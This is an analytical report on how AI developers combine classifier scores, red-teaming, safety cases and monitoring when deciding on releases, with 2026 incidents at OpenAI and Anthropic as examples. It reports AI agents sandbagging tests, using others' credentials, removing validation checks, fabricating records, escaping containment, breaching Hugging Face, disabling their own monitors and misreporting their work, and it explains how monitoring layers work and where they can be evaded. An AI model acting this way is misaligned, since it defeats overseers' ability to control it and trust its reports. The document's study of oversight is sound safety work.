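The 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through. Suppose the old classifier diverted 10,000 biology requests, of which 10 were harmful, and the new one diverts 1,500. Those 1,500 might include all 10 harmful requests or only 5. In the second case, half of the harmful requests that the old classifier caught now get through, but the number of fallbacks is the same.

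There is reason to think the change was sound. A detailed constitution and new training examples can help a classifier separate harmless requests from harmful ones, which raising the threshold alone would not do. The first cases Anthropic allowed through, such as questions about symptoms, are also far from weapons research. But the company's own diagram shows the boundary moving closer to the dangerous requests, so a bypass that once exposed only harmless material may now expose something worse.

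To show that the restriction was safe to lift, Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones it had not used in training, and publish each classifier's miss rate with the number of requests tested. An overall rate for a broad category would reveal little about which requests get through, though Anthropic might worry about helping attackers and does withhold some details of its classifiers for security.

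In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, because the new model was better at cyber tasks. It still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The unrestricted version, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also covers the launch.

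## Combining the score with other evidence

Anthropic couldn't justify releasing Fable 5 on its classifiers' results alone, since classifiers offer little protection against stolen weights or misbehaviour by the model itself. Any developer who weighs a risk score against other evidence needs a rule for combining them if they disagree.

### What other evidence can reveal

Capability tests measure whether a model can cause a harm, usually with its safeguards off. If it can't, the classifier's miss rate matters little. A low classifier score doesn't show that a model is incapable, because a capable model may have refused to help. But a model may hide its abilities in capability tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with very dangerous hacking abilities that evaluators rate as a medium risk because it underperforms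 on purpose.

Expert red-teaming can uncover failures that are missing from a classifier's training data because nobody has labelled them yet. OpenAI now has AI agents do some of this work. They change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Because the agents search for the worst behaviour, their findings show what can happen but not how often. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests, which it can use to measure how often later models fail in the same way.

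Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, may show why a model behaved well. Two models could give the same harmless answers and get the same risk scores, even if one behaved well only because it recognised the test. Balesni and colleagues suggest that researchers might find ways to detect whether a model is trying to tell staged situations from real opportunities to misbehave. Such methods are still mostly at the research stage. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

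Past incidents show what models have done when given real tools and faced with obstacles. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 test of whether a model could cite public data. When the model couldn't find the information, it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that file. A classifier that looked only for dangerous text would probably have found nothing wrong. But incident records include only failures that someone noticed in earlier models.

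Security reviews cover attackers who avoid the classifier, for example by stealing the model's weights. The scope of the release affects how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the developer could reverse it, although it is not evidence about the model.

Other evidence can also show what a test score can be trusted for. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison showed that a test can exaggerate how often models ignore warnings in real use. But according to OpenAI, the models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models.

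### Four rules for combining results

| Rule | The developer releases the model if | If a test is missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test must pass | Every result is within its limit | No release | Each added test holds back more safe models |
| Any serious finding vetoes | Nobody has found a serious problem | Release can go ahead | It rewards not looking |
| Weighted total | The combined score is within a limit | Depends on the formula | Good results can hide a very bad one |
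| Written argument | Reviewers find the argument sound | Reviewers should notice the gap | A skilled writer can explain away bad results |

Requiring every test to pass is strict, but its cost grows quickly. Suppose each of five independent tests wrongly holds back a safe model 5% of the time. Together they hold it back 23% of the time:

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226

With ten tests, 40% of safe models would be wrongly held back. To bring that share back to 5% with five tests, each test could wrongly hold back only about 1% of safe models. The developer would have to loosen the limits to get there, which would let more unsafe models pass.

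If the developer allowed a second attempt at any failed test, and the results were independent, the five tests would hold back only about 1.2% of safe models. But unsafe models would also get another chance to pass, as they do when a developer keeps testing new checkpoints. It is better to investigate a failure, and to repeat the test only if the investigation finds an error in the test itself.

A veto works well for findings so serious that no other result could make up for them, such as a reliable way to get instructions for a biological weapon. The developer has to define "serious" beforehand, because a good red team nearly always finds something. The developer also has to require a minimum amount of searching. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid a veto is to hire a weak red team or give it little time.

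A weighted total makes sense when the scores measure the same thing. Anthropic's later system gives nearly equal weight to a probe and a second classifier, since both estimate whether the same exchange is harmful. A weighted total makes much less sense when the scores measure different dangers. Suppose a developer rates five dangers from 0 to 100, weights them equally and releases any model that averages 25 or less. A model rated 5 on four dangers and 90 on the fifth averages 22 and passes. A model rated 30 on all five fails, though it may well be safer.

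A written argument can account for how results affect each other. For instance, a model that misuses a web browser in testing may still be safe to release without internet access. This flexibility also makes it easier for a company to argue for a release it already wants. A sensible compromise is to make a few conditions compulsory and use a written argument for everything else.

OpenAI sets a compulsory condition for deployment but relies on judgement to decide whether a model meets it. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* forbids deploying a model with High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. To assess whether it has, an internal group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, evaluates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

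Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, favour conditions that outsiders can check. Their standard pairs a measure of danger with a measure of control. For example, once a model can build exploits against well-defended systems, its developer might have to stop unless it can show that the safeguards miss fewer than 1% of harmful runs. The developer should also explain why meeting that condition keeps the remaining risk within a stated limit.

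Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and all received marks below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The marks cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its mark suggests. But without a stated limit, an outsider can't check whether a low classifier score was enough to justify deployment.

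### Safeguards that fail together

How much protection defence in depth gives depends on whether the safeguards miss the same cases.

Testing two safeguards separately isn't enough to determine how often harmful requests will get past both, because that depends on how many of the same requests they miss. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past safeguard A. If safeguard B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 10 of those 100, so the joint miss rate is 1%. If B misses 60 of them, the joint miss rate is 6%, even though each safeguard's own miss rate is still 10%.

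Adding a third safeguard with a 10% miss rate would cut the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1% if all errors were independent. If each added safeguard instead missed 60% of what the earlier ones had missed, the third would cut the joint miss rate only from 6% to 3.6%.

Classifiers trained on the same data tend to share its mistakes. If labellers marked a certain kind of disguised request as harmless, every classifier trained on those labels may learn to do the same. If the examples left out a type of attack, none of the classifiers will have been trained on it. A shared base model causes similar problems. If that model can't read a rare language or a cipher, the classifiers built from it probably can't either. Shared weaknesses could affect systems with many layers, such as OpenAI's internal monitoring, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes as running from probes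 to an investigative agent. If several layers share a base model, the number of layers will overstate the protection.

Even safeguards built by different teams from different data may fail together, because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose one harmful request in six is hard, and each of two safeguards catches all the easy ones but independently misses 60% of the hard ones. Each safeguard then misses 10% of harmful requests, and 6% get past both (one-sixth of 36%).

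Shared mistakes can also make a test understate a safeguard's miss rate. Suppose a safeguard passes 100 of 1,000 harmful answers and flags the other 900. A judge with the same base model recognises only 40 of the 100 passed answers as harmful, and 860 of the 900 flagged ones. A tester who trusts the judge will count 40 misses among 900 harmful answers and report a miss rate of 4.4%, when the true rate is 10%.

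Few studies have measured joint errors directly, but some published results suggest the range. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Llama Guard 4 checked each reply three times, and 11.9% of the harmful replies got past all three checks. If the checks had been independent, fewer than 0.2% would have. Using different classifiers together gave more encouraging results, both in that study and for Anthropic's probe and second classifier.

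Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. When a configuration error let an OpenAI model in training reach the internet in September 2026, a monitor caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A configuration error has no obvious bearing on whether a monitor can read the model's actions. A model could still deliberately defeat both the internet restriction and the monitor, for instance by disguising its actions while it looked for a way out.

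A developer can measure the overlap by running safeguard B on the harmful cases that safeguard A missed. If each safeguard misses 10% of harmful cases, A will miss about 30 out of 300. B should miss about three of those 30 if its errors are independent of A's, but about 18 if it misses 60% of the cases A missed. Thirty cases are too few to estimate the joint miss rate precisely, but they are enough to tell these two situations apart. The test would support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 1% only if none of the 300 cases got past both safeguards.

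### A short safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough. Reviewers can then examine each step of the argument.

Suppose a developer wants to let verified defenders use a candidate model to build exploits for flaws in their own software. The main claim is that this won't lead to an unacceptable increase in attacks on other people's systems. A short safety case might support it as follows:

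| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The safeguard classifier misses fewer than 1% of agent runs that attack other people's systems | It caught all 300 such runs in an untouched test set |
| Those runs resemble the attacks that people will attempt | Expert red-teaming and records of past attacks |
| Only verified defenders can use the model | Identity checks, and failed attempts to take over approved accounts |
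| Nobody can run the model without the classifier | A security review covering the weights and staff access |
| The model won't attack other systems on its own initiative | Adversarial audits and monitored internal use |
| The developer can withdraw access before a bypass spreads | A timed drill |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of attempts, harm and benefit, compared with a limit set in advance |

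The score supports only the claim about the classifier's miss rate. Even that claim applies to real use only if the test runs resemble real attacks, which the score can't establish.

A much better score might therefore strengthen the main claim only slightly. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone gets past the classifier and causes a serious attack, and an independent 3% chance that someone steals the weights and uses them to cause one. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 4%. Making the first kind of attack ten times less likely lowers the total only to about 3.1%. At that point the developer should focus on securing the weights.

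Each row also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the 300 runs support a miss rate below 1% only if they are independent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an earlier AI safety case for leaving out this step. That case claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, then went straight to the evidence without explaining why it was enough.

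The claim about the model's own initiative is the hardest to support. Balesni and colleagues study the case of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They divide the risk into three parts:

P(harm from scheming) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

With invented values of 50%, 10% and 20% for the formula's three probabilities, the risk is 1%. If the chance that a capable model will scheme is 40% instead of 10%, the risk is 4%. A judge's low scores are meant to show that this chance is small, but a scheming model would try to score low too. Balesni and colleagues consider the science too immature for the main argument to rest on showing that a model is unlikely to scheme. They also expect numbers from current methods to be badly calibrated, and admit that many of the assumptions their arguments need have not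 been confidently met. The formula is still useful because it shows which part of the argument lacks evidence.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation, is testing a similar set of claims at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four: training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will need training records for the first claim and logs of internal use for the third. The claims also depend on each other, since a log with no alerts is good evidence for the third claim only if the monitor could have detected an attempt.

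### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have reached that standard. It had already applied part of the idea in August, when it said it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

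The Indian Express summarises the September guidelines. They recommend that developers:

- clean training data with AI agents and manual checks, and penalise models that exploit their test environments;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set blocking thresholds for this;
- prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it;
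- have models from the training run attack the sandbox, then close the gaps they find;
- store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them;
- run a live monitor with a low miss rate, which can alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

The blocking thresholds differ from an ordinary limit on a risk score because they concern whether the developer can trust the test results. Choosing what to measure is difficult. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all conventional tests when asked, so a strict limit on how often a model can do this would block almost any ordinary test. A limit on how often the model mentions being tested would be easier to meet, but a model that noticed the test without mentioning it would pass. The Indian Express gives no values for the thresholds.

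The guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not deployment of the finished model. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. During internal deployment, it tests alignment and watches the model closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

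IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that frontier models have no live internet access during training, but staff can later give a model access to more of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. A clean record from one stage is therefore weak evidence for the next, because the model may have lacked the means to do anything worse. OpenAI also concedes that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them. A separate review at each stage makes sense only if reviewers require new evidence about the access the model is about to gain.

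Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's rule that governance councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The quoted rule doesn't list the factors the councils must weigh, so it doesn't settle whether a low classifier score could make up for a poor result elsewhere.

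### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

British authorities formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In aerospace, they say, the argument that an engine is safe relies on how engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout its development, and tests are only one part of it. Many AI safety cases instead argue that the finished model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong, and a low score from a judge is evidence of this kind.

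Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a way to approve a decision after it has been made. To avoid this, a developer would start the case early, keep a log of hazards, record what it did about each one and update the case until it retired the model. Someone would also have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case would involve collecting evidence throughout development.

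OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly on AI systems, and think formal proofs will probably not work for models this complex. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks between 8% and 34% against standards adapted from such industries, and say low marks may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculate that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54%, so inexperience explains only part of the gap.

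The reply explains well why the evidence is weaker than in aviation, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. If nobody can yet predict how a new model will behave, the developer has more reason to begin with a small release that it can reverse. OpenAI's September guidelines answer one of the criticisms, since they cover how a company trains a model as well as how it tests the result. They don't yet provide agreed standards like those an aircraft maker has to meet.

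### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published those guidelines on the same day it confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. It did better than earlier models on "laziness", by which Jain meant how a model pursues a task when it meets obstacles.

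Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Training that rewards persistence could make a model less likely to give up at the first obstacle but more likely to bypass restrictions it should respect. Overstepping is more dangerous when the model also gives an incomplete account of its work, because the user is less likely to notice that it did something it shouldn't have.

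The rule for combining the evidence could have decided the outcome. The model would have failed if it had to meet every requirement, and a veto rule would have blocked it if the breach of authorisation was serious enough. Under a weighted total, the improvement on laziness might have made up for both shortfalls. The improvement didn't outweigh them in this case, but we don't know which rule OpenAI used. A written judgement, or a total that gave heavy weight to authorisation, could have led to the same decision.

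In its public explanation, OpenAI named the areas in which the model fell short but gave no scores, limits or numbers of test cases. It is also unclear from Jain's statement whether the model overstepped more often than its predecessor or only more often than OpenAI would accept. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the decision was, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had to meet the same standard. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals of permission, exceed their permissions, or hide obstacles that kept them from finishing a task.

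## Monitoring after release and restoring restrictions

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to selected users and then to the public, and learn from each stage before starting the next. It also has to be ready to withdraw access.

### Widening access in steps

Before the first step, the developer should write down what would justify each move forward and what would require a move back. Otherwise it could choose these conditions after seeing the results. The table shows a possible plan, with invented numbers, for the exploit-building model in the earlier safety case.

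| Step | Condition for starting | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of the developer's staff | The monitor catches all 300 serious cases in an untouched test set | Nobody can clear a serious alert within 30 minutes |
| 50 approved organisations | 60 days of internal use with no attack on an outside system | One confirmed attack, or an estimated miss rate above 10% |
| All verified defenders | 60 more days without an attack, and evidence from live use that the miss rate is below 5% | The same, or a change of model or classifier that nobody has tested |

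Expanding access in small steps limits how much the developer relies on each incident-free period. Suppose 2,000 people use a model daily for 60 days without a serious incident. That is 120,000 user-days, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 1 incident in 40,000 user-days. At that rate, 20,000 daily users would have an average of one incident every two days, and a million would have 25 a day. These limits assume that the new users resemble the old ones, which is doubtful if the old ones were vetted.

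OpenAI had written some of its conditions in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a model with Critical capability during development as well as before deployment. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. A condition for restoring restrictions should work the same way, because proof may come only when the model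 causes harm.

### Signs that a threshold no longer fits

A threshold can stop working after release because of drift, a gradual change in what users ask or how the model behaves. Developers can look for drift by comparing the share of cases in each score band with the share at launch. If more cases start to score just below the threshold, attackers may have learned how to stay under it, or harmless users may have found a new use for the product. Someone has to read a sample of those cases to find out which explanation is right.

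The total number of flags is a poor measure of whether a classifier is still catching harmful requests. Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 harmful requests and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones, for a total of 1,089. If a new bypass raises the miss rate to 60%, the total falls only to 1,039. Chance moves the daily total by about 33 in either direction, and a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.05% would hide the drop.

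Measuring flag rates separately for each group of users can reveal problems that the overall rate hides. If a product launches in a new language that makes up 2% of its traffic, and the classifier flags nothing in that language, the overall flag rate will fall by only about 2% of its previous value. When one group has an unusually high rate, its members may be sending more harmful requests, or the classifier may be wrongly flagging harmless ones. Reviewers can tell which by comparing the share of correct flags in each group.

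Successful appeals point to false alarms, but only among people who know that the classifier blocked them and think an appeal is worth the trouble. Misses don't lead to appeals, and although incident reports reveal some of them, the reports often arrive late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. A developer that requires 60 days without incidents should therefore leave time for reports to arrive before deciding that the requirement has been met.

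Users' unhappiness is another signal. OpenAI uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and finds misaligned behaviour about twice as often in those conversations. This helps reviewers decide which conversations to read, but it won't reveal most misuse, because someone who gets the dangerous help they wanted has no reason to be upset.

Changing either the classifier or the model it monitors can invalidate a threshold. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to The Stack, OpenAI's evaluations found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A monitor that worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore miss more on Astra at the same threshold. The developer should measure the miss rate again before the new model goes live, since drift would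 show up only after users had encountered the problem. In its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and the model's own alignment as the main one.

After release, a developer can also check its forecasts of misbehaviour against live traffic, though a judge with a high miss rate will make a bad forecast look accurate.

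### Estimating what the classifier missed

Reviewers usually read the cases that a classifier flags, so they learn how many flags are correct but not how many harmful cases the classifier missed. Suppose they confirm 900 harmful cases among the flags. The miss rate is 10% if the classifier passed another 100 harmful cases and 50% if it passed another 900, and reviewers can't tell which from the flagged cases alone.

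The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged cases. If reviewers read a random 50,000 of 1,000,000 unflagged cases (5%) and find 5 harmful ones, the best estimate of the total is 5 × 20, or 100 harmful cases.

With only five finds, chance can affect the estimate a great deal. The 95% interval for the expected number of finds is about 1.62 to 11.67, which multiplied by 20 gives about 32 to 233 harmful cases among the million. With 900 confirmed catches, the miss rate is about 10%, but it could plausibly be from 3% to 21%. If the reviewers had found nothing, there could still be about 60 harmful cases among the million.

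These figures assume that the reviewers catch every harmful case in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, five finds imply about 125 cases. Harmless cases wrongly marked as harmful could easily outnumber the five real ones, so a second person should check every find. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but five messages from one conversation are closer to one find than to five.

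Reading 50,000 cases at a minute each takes more than 800 hours. Reviewers can use that time better by reading a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 100,000 of the million cases scored in that range and contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If reviewers read 25,000 cases from that group and 25,000 from the other 900,000, each harmful case they find counts as 4 in the first group and 36 in the second. The standard error of their estimate then falls from about 45 cases to about 32. They still need to read some of the lowest-scoring cases, because any kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise will end up there.

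Random review is a poor way to find the rarest and most serious harms. If five such cases got through in a million, a 5% sample would have a 77% chance of containing none of them.

### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI uses random review in the system that monitors its own agents. It described an early version on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and a fuller one on 29 October. The times, costs and results below are the company's own figures. NDTV Profit describes four layers in the October version:

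| Layer | Who or what checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes of the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1 | A model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2 | An investigating agent that reconstructs events and can run code in isolation | It can alert people directly or pass the case to layer 3 |
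| 3 | For sensitive work, an automated investigation using network logs and other outside records | It decides whether to alert people |

OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible and accepts the false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI sends the random 5% to the reviewing model because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes flagged 5% of activity, this sample would nearly double the reviewing model's work, from 5% of all activity to 9.75%.

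The reviewing model may share the probes' blind spots, so people would also have to read a random sample of what it passes.

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and staff use of Codex are the most sensitive activity, so they skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

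In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, though this varied widely. The cost would probably be much higher without probes that need little computation to select which activity gets closer review. The January 2026 edition of *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent research, notes that Google DeepMind's system, like Anthropic's, starts with probes. Both systems were built to stop misuse by people, and neither addresses models that learn in training to evade the probes.

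OpenAI tries to avoid teaching its models to evade monitors. When a monitor flags something during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding misconduct. As a result, the monitor's alerts don't by themselves correct the behaviour.

### From an alert to a pause

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. By October, high-priority security alerts typically reached its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. The two figures measure different intervals, so they don't show that the system became twice as fast.

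OpenAI's August rule for responding to alerts is more useful. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some critical alerts can now pause the activity automatically.

This makes stopping the default. OpenAI's staff had more discretion on 27 June, when a security tool alerted them to suspicious activity that they traced to agents using an improvised message board. They decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had noticed the board about a month earlier. Under the August rule, the staff would have had to stop the evaluation unless they could show that the alert was false, even if it didn't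 seem serious. The rule will also stop some harmless work when an alert is hard to investigate.

Outside customers get less of this protection. In the external version of the system, OpenAI's human reviewers don't routinely see flagged cases. According to the company's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can block further execution for some types of connection but can only alert the customer for others. It doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks still apply. A clean record from internal use is therefore weaker evidence about general release than it seems, because some of the safeguards that produced it are missing for outside customers.

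### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation, but it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes such an alert would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents "well before" they reached external services.

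The 30-hour margin is impressive and suggests that leaving the monitors off was a serious mistake. But replaying a known incident is an easier test than detecting a new one. OpenAI built the system after studying what these agents did, so it knew what the monitors had to catch. Diario TI also points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay. Even without these problems, one catch in one trial is consistent with a miss rate as high as 95%.

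A replay also can't show what people would do with the alert. The June warning reached staff in time, but they let the evaluation continue. A better test would use incidents that the system's builders have never seen and run until somebody stopped the agents.

### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model in training got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody had prepared the monitors for this incident. It doesn't show how often they catch escapes, though, because an escape that no monitor detected would be missing from the record.

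The run should have stopped automatically but continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the August rule applied to this alert, the teams should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false.

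OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune reports that the company resumed them on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began. By that count, the pause began on the day of the escape, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, when the company announced it.

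The red-teaming during the pause found much more than the original gap. Agents moved between systems, communicated across barriers meant to isolate them, and exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. If OpenAI had required only that the original gap be closed, it could have resumed training with these weaknesses in place. The company resumed training but kept the models off the internet, according to The Straits Times. It had taken a similar partial step earlier in the year with its long-horizon model.

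OpenAI also changed how it stops a run. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that every research job must check with before getting output from a model. Once someone orders a job to stop, the service blocks further output within 35 seconds, without relying on the job's own software. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room denies all requests if it fails. Each research job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case.

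The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. Without an automatic pause, an agent might act for 30 minutes before the next check, the alert might take 15 minutes to reach people, and they might spend another 30 trying to clear the alert. The total would be about 76 minutes, even if Control Room worked perfectly. The September run continued for more than twice that long after its escape. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs because of false alerts.

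Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. The company should therefore set the conditions for resuming before the next incident.

### When a monitor is quiet

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's monitoring during internal work. A day without alerts may therefore mean only that the monitor wasn't working. This matters most for conditions like the 60 days without an attack in the plan above, which a disabled monitor would make easier to meet.

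The developer can test for this by sending known harmful cases through the monitor at random times. If the monitor catches every such case while it is running but is off a tenth of the time, there is a 96% chance that it will miss at least one of 30 planted cases. The developer should also record how much activity the monitor screened each day, and count a day towards the 60 days only if it can show that the monitor worked all day.

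The monitored agents must not be able to change the monitor, its alerts or these records. They also shouldn't be able to tell which cases are planted, since they might then disable the monitor for all cases except those.

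## Assigning responsibility for the decision

After an agent escaped from its environment in September 2026, OpenAI described confusion over whether the run should have been stopped. The monitors had raised the alert within 15 minutes, so the delay came after the alert. A person has to decide how to respond to a classifier's score or alert and take responsibility for the result.

### What people choose

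Suppose a safeguard classifier misses 4 of 500 harmful cases in a properly run test. At 95% confidence, this result meets one developer's 2% limit on the miss rate. A developer with a 1% limit could accept only 1 miss in 500 and would have to refuse the release. The two developers reach different decisions from the same classifier and scores because they have made different judgements about how much harm is tolerable.

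People also choose which harm to test for, which cases count as harmful and who is exempt from a restriction. For example, OpenAI's staff decided to let verified defenders access exploits that the public could not. If one of those defenders misuses an exploit, a low risk score on the request doesn't explain why that person had access.

Developers acknowledge that they rely on judgement and not on scores alone. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI describes its decisions about capability thresholds as holistic judgements based on all available evidence.

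### A model decision record

A written record lets others check the judgement later. The table shows an example record, with invented details, for the exploit-building model in the earlier safety case.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Verified defenders may build exploits for flaws in their own software |
| Versions | Model checkpoint 14; safeguard classifier 3.2, with the prompt of 2 March |
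| Earlier attempts | Classifier 3.1 missed 6 of 300 other harmful runs, so the developer retrained it |
| Test set | 300 harmful and 600 harmless agent runs that nobody used in development |
| Error rates, with 95% limits | Missed 0 of 300 (true rate up to 1%); wrongly flagged 12 of 600 (true rate 1.0% to 3.5%) |
| Threshold and reason | 0.20; a miss rate above 1% would exceed the risk limit agreed in January |
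| Contrary evidence | A red team got through by splitting an attack between two accounts. The developer now links related accounts, and 40 further attempts failed |
| Dissent | The security lead wanted 100 more attempts before release |
| Overrides | One customer joined before its identity check was complete |
| Signatory | A named executive with the power to refuse |
| Review date | In 60 days, or at once if the model, classifier, prompt or threshold changes |

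The entries most likely to embarrass the developer are also the most useful. After 40 failed attempts, up to about 7% of such attacks could still succeed. A hundred more failed attempts would have lowered that limit to about 2%, so the security lead had a good argument for more testing, and the signatory should have to write down why they rejected it. The override matters because the safety case claimed that only verified defenders could use the model, and that claim was false for one customer on the day of release.

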